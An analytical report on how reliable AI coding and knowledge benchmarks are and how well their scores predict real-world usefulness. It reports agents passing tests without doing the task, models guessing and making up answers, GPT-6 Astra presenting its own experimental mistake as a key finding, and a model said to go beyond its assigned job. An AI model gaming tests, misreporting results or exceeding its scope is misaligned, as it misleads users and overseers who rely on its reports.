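OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI had introduced it in September 2025, with 1,865 longer tasks from 41 software projects. Deng and Da (2025) reported in *SWE-Bench Pro* that people had checked every task and added enough context to make it solvable. They kept two of the benchmark's three parts private to limit contamination and made the third, with 731 tasks, public.

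The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also switched its public dashboard to the new benchmark. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that developers were moving to it and that it would give a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited those tasks as well. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents investigated each one inside its software project before a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

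OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports 200 broken tasks (27.4%) from the agents and researchers, and 249 (34.1%) from the engineers. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The faults fell into four groups:

- tests that insist on details the instructions don't mention
- instructions that leave out behaviour the tests check for
- instructions that point towards the wrong behaviour
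- tests so weak that an incomplete repair can pass

The engineers and the agents disagreed most about weak tests. The engineers identified them as the most common fault in 9.4% of all public tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The number of broken tasks could be higher than either count, because nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks as thoroughly.

Even without the audit's examples, the top score shows that models can pass some broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but only 531 tasks were sound by the lower count of faults. At least 56 passes must have come from broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Weak tests can't explain all of these passes, because they were the main fault in only about 30 tasks by one count and 69 by the other. Models must also have passed some tasks with other faults, perhaps by guessing a requirement from nearby code or remembering it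 from the original project.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on 8 July 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*), less than five months after making it. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Others kept using it, including *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), an August report on a scientific model, which still describes all 1,865 tasks as "human-verified".

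OpenAI has a stake in these findings. When it released GPT-5.5 in April, it reported that the model scored 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.3%. That is a reason to want outside checks, but not to dismiss the audit, especially as OpenAI was criticising a benchmark it had itself recommended.

A repair can pass every test in a sound set and still be one that the project's maintainers would reject. Agents also sometimes pass tests without doing the task. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long software jobs, recorded attempts to do this in 13.8% of runs.

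### What the footnotes disclose

OpenAI's and Anthropic's footnotes about memorisation differ in how much they disclose. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) marks the SWE-Bench Pro result with an asterisk. Ganhotra quotes the footnote's warning that "labs have noted evidence of memorization".

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it said its checks had flagged possible memorisation on some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and a multilingual version, but that Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 held up without those problems. This is useful evidence that the newer model really was better than the older one. However, in the note Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged problems or either model's score without them, and it makes no claim about Opus 4.7's lead over other companies' models.

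### Finding bad questions from the pattern of answers

Having five or six engineers read every task is expensive. Truong and colleagues at Stanford developed a cheaper first step, which is to look for questions that good models get wrong and weak models get right.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the usual practice of summing up a model in one average score. If that score captures everything the benchmark reveals about the model's ability, they show that the answers must follow this formula, known as the Rasch model:

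chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty of the question − ability of the model))

This is Arena's rating formula on a different scale, with the question in place of the rival model. A more capable model has a better chance of answering each question correctly. Models that get one question right should therefore tend to get any other question right too, and no two questions should be negatively correlated. A question that correlates negatively with many others is suspect.

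One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, is meant to test whether a model will write a negative stereotype. The prompt, written in heavy slang, requests a story about a scheming "bird" who runs a technology company, where "bird" means a woman. Models that missed the slang wrote about actual birds and got better marks than those that understood it.

The researchers applied the method to nine benchmarks, using answers from 40 to 91 models on each. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions per benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 had real faults. In a Thai-language exam, scanning software had misread the numeral seven as the similar-looking three, so the correct answer to one question was missing from the options.

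The 5% figure in the Stanford paper is the share of invalid questions in a single benchmark, GSM8K, and comes from Vendrow and colleagues. *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), an article from the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, misreports it as meaning that as many as one in twenty benchmarks are invalid. That is the project's best-known figure, but the paper contains no such estimate. Even for GSM8K, 5% may be low, because the labels the Stanford researchers used mark 88 of 997 questions as invalid, almost 9%.

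The rate is far higher if it includes mistakes by the grading software. Truong and colleagues found about 30 invalid questions among the first 100 in GSM8K, nearly all because of the grader. On one question, it accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". This was the grader for one leaderboard, HELM, and another might mark the same answers correctly. Such faults can still change a ranking substantially. DeepSeek-R1 was third from the bottom on GSM8K before the revision and second from the top after it.

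The method works best with 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. It can flag a sound question if the question needs a different skill from the rest, and it gives no information about a question that every model gets right or every model gets wrong.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used a related method to look for models that had learned a benchmark's mistakes. They compared 114 models on seven benchmarks, including several that test reward models, which developers use to score answers while training other models. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong stored answer, though another language model did most of the judging.

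On the items with wrong answers, one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the stored answer 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. It also ranked high on the leaderboard for RewardBench 2, one of these benchmarks. Land and Bikel can't tell whether the model had trained on the test data by accident or whether its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Either way, it is a real example like model B, which earned points by matching answers that a better model would have had no reason to give.

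### A score with its audit attached

Ganhotra proposes a rule against such scores: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also publish how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details its tests depend on, what its makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would also report a separate score for that part.

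The second score would help most. In the invented benchmark of 500 tasks, dropping the 50 faulty ones would give model A 98% and model B 94%, which is the right order. Buyers could see the difference without reading the audit. Ganhotra is particularly worried about buyers, such as an engineering director who reorganises a team around a model because a sales presentation lists its SWE-bench Verified score as 70%.

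OpenAI met part of this standard in 2024, when it published its reviewers' labels for every task. As Ganhotra points out, it didn't do so for either of its 2026 audits, so other testers can't remove the same tasks and recalculate the rankings. But full details would include the tests' hidden requirements, which could end up in the next model's training data. A list of the faulty tasks, without the reasons, would let testers calculate a second score and would reveal much less.

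Private benchmarks are harder to fit into the scheme. The GPT-5.5 announcement includes a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", with coding tasks that OpenAI estimates would take a person a median of 20 hours. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also publish results from their own tests. Ganhotra wants the same disclosures for these tests, but objects that nobody outside the companies can check the numbers. An audit record wouldn't remove that objection, because outsiders would have to take the record on trust too.

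OpenAI's main lesson from SWE-bench Verified was that the field needs more privately written tests, since public ones leak. But keeping a test private also makes its mistakes harder for outsiders to find. On Expert-SWE, a private test, OpenAI reports 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4, and leaves the columns for Claude and Gemini blank. A developer could reduce this problem by letting an independent auditor inspect the tasks and run rival models on them under a confidentiality agreement.

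## Basic failures that leaderboards do not count

A benchmark with sound questions and a correct grader can still give a high score to a model that fails at simple things. Most graders check only the final answer or the finished task, not how many broken requests the model sent along the way or whether a customer's software could have read its reply.

### Tool calls that fail

An agent uses a tool by writing a structured request, which must match a schema that lists the required fields and the type of value each one takes. A train-booking request would fail if it had no date, or if it gave "14 March" where the schema requires 2026-03-14. A coding benchmark usually checks only the finished repair, so an agent that sends six bad requests and then recovers gets the same mark as one that sends none. A customer would have to wait for the extra calls and pay for them.

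Small error rates matter because agents make many calls. If each call works 98% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that 20 calls all work is 0.98^20, or about 67%.

| Calls that work | Chance of 20 in a row | Chance of 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Software that retries each failed call once would raise the 67% to about 99% if failures were independent. They rarely are, since a model that has misread a schema will probably misread it again. Retrying also can't fix a well-formed request for the wrong day. Even so, the same model can look almost faultless in a benchmark scaffold that retries and unreliable in a product that doesn't.

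Fronset, which sells a service for routing requests to models, publishes the share of attempts that return a usable answer without repair or retry. Fronset's *A Newer Model Version Can Be Less Reliable on the First Attempt* reports rates between 95.3% and 99.9% for November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned a usable answer on 97.8% of 5,793 attempts, while the older Sonnet 4.6 did so on 98.5% of 22,204. That gap is more than three standard errors, so it probably isn't chance, but the two models may have received different kinds of request.

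Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate in the same month that it led Arena's text ranking. A usable answer can still be wrong, and Fronset warns against comparing models from different groups in its data. Fronset also has a commercial reason to show that models differ in ways that make a router useful.

### Broken formats and stray characters

Suppose a shop's software prompts a model to return a product's category and price as JSON, a common format for structured data, with no other text. The model gets both values right but writes "Sure, here you go:" above them, so the software can't parse the reply. A benchmark that accepts harmless variations would probably give the reply full marks.

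Stray characters and mixed languages can go undetected for the same reason. A Chinese word in the middle of an English explanation doesn't change the final answer that the grader extracts. DeepSeek released an update to reduce both faults after users complained. Multilingual benchmarks can miss them too. Artificial Analysis bases its multilingual index on a multiple-choice exam and extracts the chosen letter automatically, so a model could switch out of Swahili halfway through its reasoning without losing points.

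Some of these faults are also too rare for a benchmark to find. If one reply in 1,000 contains a stray character, a test with 500 replies has a 61% chance of containing none. A tester who sees no failures in 500 independent trials can find the highest plausible failure rate, p, by asking when a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.6%

A perfect result on 500 trials is compatible with up to 6,000 failures in a million uses. That figure comes from the usual shortcut of dividing three by the number of trials to estimate the highest plausible failure rate. Ruling out more than 100 failures in a million would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, many times the size of most benchmarks.

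### Invented facts

Ordinary accuracy scores reward guessing. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. For the other 30, one outputs "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets ten right. The model that guesses scores 80% and the other scores 70%, even though the guessing model gives 20 false answers.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that penalises this. Models answer difficult factual questions without tools, after an instruction to answer only if they are confident. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The grader accepts 24.8, marks 25 as partly correct and 28.0 as incorrect, and records "I'm not certain" as no attempt. The two main measures are:

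net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

In the example, the careful model has a net score of 70 and the guesser has 60. The hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't give the right answer.

In the original results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, only 4.8 points, with 36% accuracy. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and placed fourth of 36. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

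Models now know much more, but many still guess. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version of the test, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%, at certain settings. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, ranks third with 8%, so a low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much.

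The Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%, so the careful model in the example would beat the guesser by four index points. The index therefore does discourage reckless guessing, but a model can easily make up the lost points with better scores elsewhere. If GPT-6.2 Astra cut its hallucination rate from 59% to 4%, it would gain less than three points.

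Hallucination figures also depend heavily on the test. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put its hallucination rate at 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that it first gave Astra's rate as 4.2% and then, within hours, as 2%. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol also changed, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis's rates are higher partly because it picks hard questions and counts only the ones a model misses. Its 51% figure therefore doesn't mean that half of Astra's ordinary answers are false.

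A model can also invent an answer to a nonsensical question instead of rejecting it. Peter Gostev of Arena built a benchmark of about 155 such questions. One asks how much of the variation in how often a team releases software comes from its indentation style and how much from the length of its variable names. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026) reports that the GPT and Gemini models he tested accepted such questions roughly half the time. Giving a model more time to reason sometimes made it do worse, because it briefly noticed the problem and then wrote many paragraphs answering the question anyway.

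### Instructions lost over several turns

Say a shop manager tells an assistant not to email any customers. Twenty messages later the manager writes "let everyone know about the delay", and the assistant emails all the customers. A benchmark that gives every instruction in one message can't reveal this failure.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in conversations where a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The agent has to follow the company's rules while using its tools. At the end, the grader compares the company's database with the state it should be in, which catches errors that don't show in the conversation. TinyFish gives the example of an agent that tells a customer the refund has gone through, when the database shows that it went to a card the customer no longer uses.

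*τ-bench* also introduced pass^k, a measure of consistency. It is the chance that a model succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. Suppose model A always passes nine out of ten tasks and always fails the tenth, while model B has a 90% chance on every task. Both score 90% on a single attempt. Over eight attempts, A still scores 90%, but B scores 0.9^8, or 43%. A company could use A for the nine tasks and give the tenth to a person, but it couldn't fully trust B with any of the ten.

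OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks on one attempt, but Yao and colleagues found that it passed fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. The model is old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models. Some testers still measure success across repeated attempts. Artificial Analysis requires five successes out of five on its data-analysis benchmark, AA-AnalystAgent, which isn't part of its main index.

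Another strict rule is to give credit only when the model meets every requirement of a task. GDP.pdf, which tests models on questions about long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 requirements. In September the best model, GPT-6 Astra, met all the requirements on 33.2% of tasks, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If each task had the same number of requirements and they were independent, a model that met about 92% of requirements would get that result, but it would score about 92% if the test averaged over requirements instead.

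Neither rule fully measures whether a model understands what its user wants. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often can't work out what the user wanted, and tends to go beyond the job it was given. The model was second on the Intelligence Index at the time. Most reactions in the post were negative, though people who comment online aren't a random sample of users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with".

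### The same model on another company's servers

Customers often rent an open-weight model from a hosting company rather than from its developer. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, heard from users that Kimi K2 Thinking was getting odd benchmark scores. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of these scores came from wrong settings, such as the one that controls how randomly the model picks each word. But tests of many hosts then showed widespread differences between their services and Moonshot's own.

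A leaderboard with one entry for "Kimi K2 Thinking" hides these differences. Moonshot's checker sends each host the same set of requests and compares the results with those from the official service. It measures two things:

- whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as the official one
- whether each call matches the tool's schema

The first uses a statistic called F1. If the official service calls a tool on 100 requests, and a host calls one on 80 of those and on 10 others, F1 is 2 × 80 / (100 + 90), or 0.84. Full agreement gives 1.

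A hosting company's copy of a model can format every tool call correctly and still behave differently from the official version. In the November 2025 results in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the official service made 1,958 tool calls and the hosting company Fireworks made 1,703, or 13% fewer. Every call from both followed the required schema, so a test of schemas alone would have found no difference. But Fireworks' copy was apparently replying in text in many cases where the official one used a tool.

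An engineer used the checker on vLLM, a popular program for running models, and traced failures to the chat template, which marks who is speaking and which tools are available. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends versions of Kimi K2 with updated templates. The model's ability hadn't changed. Similarly, the same GPT-5.5 model had Terminal-Bench scores five points apart when run with two different scaffolds.

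Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it gains if customers distrust them. Its comparison also treats the official service as correct, so a host that reproduced all of Moonshot's mistakes about when to use a tool would get a perfect score for agreement.

### When the average rises and the worst tasks get worse

Suppose a company tests Heron, the invented bug-fixing model, on 90 routine jobs and ten in which the user changes the request halfway through. The old version succeeds on 80% of the routine jobs and 40% of the changed ones, for an average of 76%. The new version succeeds on 86% and 20%, for an average of 79.4%. It moves up the leaderboard even though it succeeds half as often when users change their requests.

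Preference leaderboards can also hide faults that models share. Arena's formula depends only on the difference between two ratings, so the ratings could stay the same if every model developed the same fault. Visitors can, however, mark both answers as bad, and Gostev calculated how often they did this when two of the top 25 models met. The rate fell from 17–20% before reasoning models appeared to about 9% in the latest period. This is real progress, but visitors still rejected both answers in about one contest in eleven.

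Dissatisfaction fell sharply on expert questions in mathematics and physics, and less on those in medicine, finance and law. On expert software questions, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. Visitors have probably started asking harder questions, so these declines may understate how much the models improved.

### Shunyu Yao's argument about test conditions

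Shunyu Yao, one of the creators of τ-bench, gave a more general explanation for the gap between scores and usefulness in the April 2025 essay *The Second Half*. Yao begins by arguing that developers now have a general recipe for raising scores. They train a very large model on language, then use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach it to reason before it acts. Because the recipe works on almost any test, models soon score well on harder tests too. SWE-Bench Pro scores have risen rapidly since then, which mostly supports this argument, even if some of the passes came from faulty tasks.

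Yao then observes that AI had beaten world champions and most exam candidates, yet the economy had barely changed, and calls this the utility problem. This is weaker evidence against benchmarks, because the economy would also change slowly if the models were useful but companies took years to reorganise around them.

Yao suggests that the root cause may be that tests differ from real work in basic ways. One of Yao's two examples is the assumption that a test should run automatically, with the agent working alone from the first instruction to the final score. Real customer service involves questions and answers throughout. Yao mentions Arena and τ-bench as exceptions. In the later *τ²-Bench*, the simulated customer also has to act, for example by restarting a phone while the agent gives directions. But a simulated customer may be clearer or more patient than a real one.

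The other assumption is that tasks are independent. A software engineer gets better at fixing bugs in a program as they get to know it, while an agent in a benchmark starts each task from scratch. Yao thinks this is why researchers have had little incentive to give agents long-term memory.

AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work that makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, still relies on both assumptions. It simulates projects lasting several weeks, but the agent can't ask the user anything and does each task in a separate run. Later tasks may come with standard reference copies of earlier work in place of the agent's own. Otherwise, one early slip could spoil every later score and make models hard to compare. But this design also means the benchmark can't measure whether a model's mistake in the first week would ruin its work in the third.

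Yao concludes that researchers should build tests closer to real use and then apply the recipe to them. This argument fits lost instructions and accumulated errors well, but it doesn't explain malformed requests or stray characters. A test with a single message and no user could catch those if its grader looked for them.

### Failures that a leaderboard could count

Testers have built benchmarks for most of the basic failures described here, and some of those benchmarks count towards a headline score. Besides the 5% for avoiding hallucination, the Intelligence Index gives 5% to GDP.pdf and 5% to AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software in which a model scores zero on a task if it breaks something it should have left alone.

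Still, a headline score usually gives these failures little weight, and testers can drop the benchmarks that measure them. In November 2025 the Intelligence Index included IFBench, which checks whether models follow precise instructions about their output, and the telecom tasks from *τ²-Bench*. A year later neither was in the index, although Artificial Analysis still ran IFBench separately.

Once testers measure a fault, developers can reduce it quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell 41 points with no loss of accuracy. Neither case proves that the benchmark prompted the fix, but both show that a model can score high without guessing often.

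A benchmark can only count faults that somebody has thought of, and often a user has to find them first. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in the same week in February 2026, had almost equal main benchmark scores, and people learned how they differed by using them on long tasks. Moonshot started checking the companies that host its models because users had complained. It now also gives these companies early access to its models so they can find faults in their own software before customers do.

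## How well test scores predict results with real users and real work

The gap between test scores and results in real use is hard to measure because users bring different problems, most of which have no known answer. Several groups have therefore given models to people whose problems had known answers, or asked professionals to judge the models' work.

### Medical advice, with and without a person

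*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best response to each from five choices, ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

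Each participant played the patient in one or two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times each.

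| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the best response, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the models did much worse than the models did alone. In every group that used a model, participants named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of their answers and chose the best response in less than 44.2%. The control group, which did not use a model, chose the best response about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate a little under half.

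Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the first message left out important details. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

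Participants also discarded some of the models' correct suggestions, choosing little better than at random. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, so a model that gave a long list had more chances to be correct than a person who wrote down one or two. This can't explain the gap in choosing a response, because everyone had to pick one of five. But for Llama 3, that gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

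### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a benchmark would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. But across the 30 combinations of model and scenario, exam scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases, the model scored over 80% on the exam questions, while fewer than 20% of the participants using it got the scenario right.

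Simulated patients were not much better at predicting results with real users. When a language model played the patient in 300 conversations, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best response 57.3% of the time, well above the rates for real participants. The simulated patients' choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the best response or none did.

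To measure how well the simulation predicted real results, the researchers fitted a line to each model's results across the ten scenarios. For the choice of response, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, with margins of error nearly as large as the slopes or larger. Slopes in that range mean that if simulated patients did 30 points better on one scenario than on another, real people did only about six to ten points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship.

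The same problem may affect benchmarks like τ-bench, in which a language model plays the customer. A shopper with an order number may be easier to imitate than someone who doesn't know which symptoms matter, but that would need checking with real shoppers.

The trial took place between August and October 2024, so its models are old. The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might try harder or panic. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but aren't sure whether people using those models would also do better. The results are strong evidence that developers can't replace a test on people with an exam, but weak evidence about how large the gap between exam scores and users' results is now.

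### Patches that maintainers would reject

In software, the people who maintain a project can judge whether a model's work is usable. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes such a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. METR asked four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

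The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. The projects had accepted all 47 years earlier, but the maintainers would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if a model passes the benchmark's tests on 70% of tasks and the maintainers would accept its patches on 34%, its adjusted acceptance rate is 34/68, or 50%. The gap between the test pass rate and the acceptance rate is then 20 points instead of 36.

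The five models' acceptance rates averaged 24 points below their benchmark scores with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. The adjustment makes sense if the maintainers rejected the human patches mainly because reviewers are inconsistent. But the human patches had already been through review and revision, while the models had only one attempt.

Maintainers rejected some patches for not fixing the reported problem and others for breaking other parts of the program. Many had poor code quality: they were verbose or didn't follow the project's style. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. A contributor could often fix such problems after one round of comments, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. METR measured what happens when a person treats the model's first attempt as finished work.

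METR also had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one task. This suggests a much smaller problem than OpenAI's audit of the benchmark did, but the two results don't conflict, because with only 27 tasks the true share of tasks where this happens could be almost 20%.

The gap between benchmark scores and acceptance rates may be growing, though the evidence is weak. Scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that had the top score at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

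Some of the study's conditions favoured the models. For instance, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask a contributor to write. But they also worked without the automatic checks they usually run on new code. METR thinks the gap makes one of its earlier findings slightly less surprising. In early 2025 it found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, at a time when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified.

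### Programmers choosing code as they work

Maintainers review code when a job is finished, whereas *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied smaller choices that programmers make while writing it. Its free extension for VS Code, a popular code editor, shows two suggested completions from different models, one above the other. The programmer accepts one with a keystroke or ignores both and keeps typing. The order is random, and both suggestions appear at the same time so that a faster model gets no advantage.

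Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The researchers ranked the models with the Bradley-Terry method, as Arena does, and measured the rank correlation between this ranking and five others. Rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlations with three coding benchmarks were 0.10, −0.10 and −0.15. The correlations with Chatbot Arena's general and coding rankings were 0.48 and 0.62.

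Ten models are too few to establish that coding benchmarks are useless for predicting what programmers prefer, though these figures are often read that way. With so few models, a measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.7. Five of the ten also had similar strengths, so small differences could easily change their order. The researchers also had ties to Chatbot Arena, which gave them some interest in showing that votes measure something benchmarks miss.

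Still, the rankings might differ for good reasons. Most of the completions had to fit between existing lines of code, a task that appears in only 2.6% of Chatbot Arena's coding questions. Many chat models were bad at it at first. Chi and colleagues found that most of the errors came from formatting or repeating existing code rather than from faulty logic. The models could write the code, but the original instructions required an awkward format. Chi and colleagues changed the instructions to let models write longer pieces of code, then automatically removed the repeated parts. On a stored set of 1,640 examples, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 56.1% to 73.0%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49%.

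Like Arena's visitors, these programmers may have judged mostly by appearance, since the median vote took seven seconds. They voted on well under 1% of the suggestions and were less likely to vote when suggestions arrived slowly.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has compared models' benchmark results with their performance on its own staff's work. It measured benchmark performance with its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. To measure performance on the work, staff listed the requirements they would expect a colleague to meet and graded the models' output against them by hand. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to a model.

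Hand grading is slow, but automatic judges can miss serious faults. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a fake 3D image produced by GPT-5.5. A judge could detect the fake only by opening the 3D project and inspecting the shapes inside, which a model won't do if it can't reliably use the software.

In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead, each averaging 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

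The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so the 65% figure doesn't mean they had done 65% of the job. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A colleague who didn't notice the mistake would have been worse off than with no report. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or asked for changes to the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

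In November, Epoch tested newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were almost tied at the top of the index. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's newer model did no better at Epoch's work than its predecessor, while Anthropic's improved by 17 points. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that on 4 November Epoch changed how it calculates its index, so the models' index scores can't show whether OpenAI's model improved more on benchmarks than at work.

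The 17-point gap is also less precise than it looks. If the November round had 11 tasks, like the October one, and the difference between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average difference would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. The true gap could then be anywhere from 2 to 32 points.

The models ranked in the opposite order on GDPx, another set of work tasks, which has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they considered it bad at software engineering. The two results could both be right, because Epoch's work is mostly research, writing and charts, and a law firm or chip designer needs other things from a model.

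An overall benchmark score also hides some of these differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the index and Fable 5.1 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. Someone choosing a model for programming would have learned more from the software score than from the overall ranking.

### Which model is better, and whether it is good enough

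The case for benchmarks is that scores on different tests tend to rise together, and higher-scoring models usually turn out to be more useful. Epoch's index depends on the first of these, since a single scale would make little sense if a model that was good at one benchmark was no more likely to be good at another. The evidence for the second is more scattered:

- METR's maintainers accepted far more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the code quality of later Claude models improved further.
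- Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that job.
- The Center for AI Safety reported a significant increase in the digital work that models can automate.

According to a February 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, progress on benchmarks meant to measure economic value should correlate with economic usefulness, but the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation.

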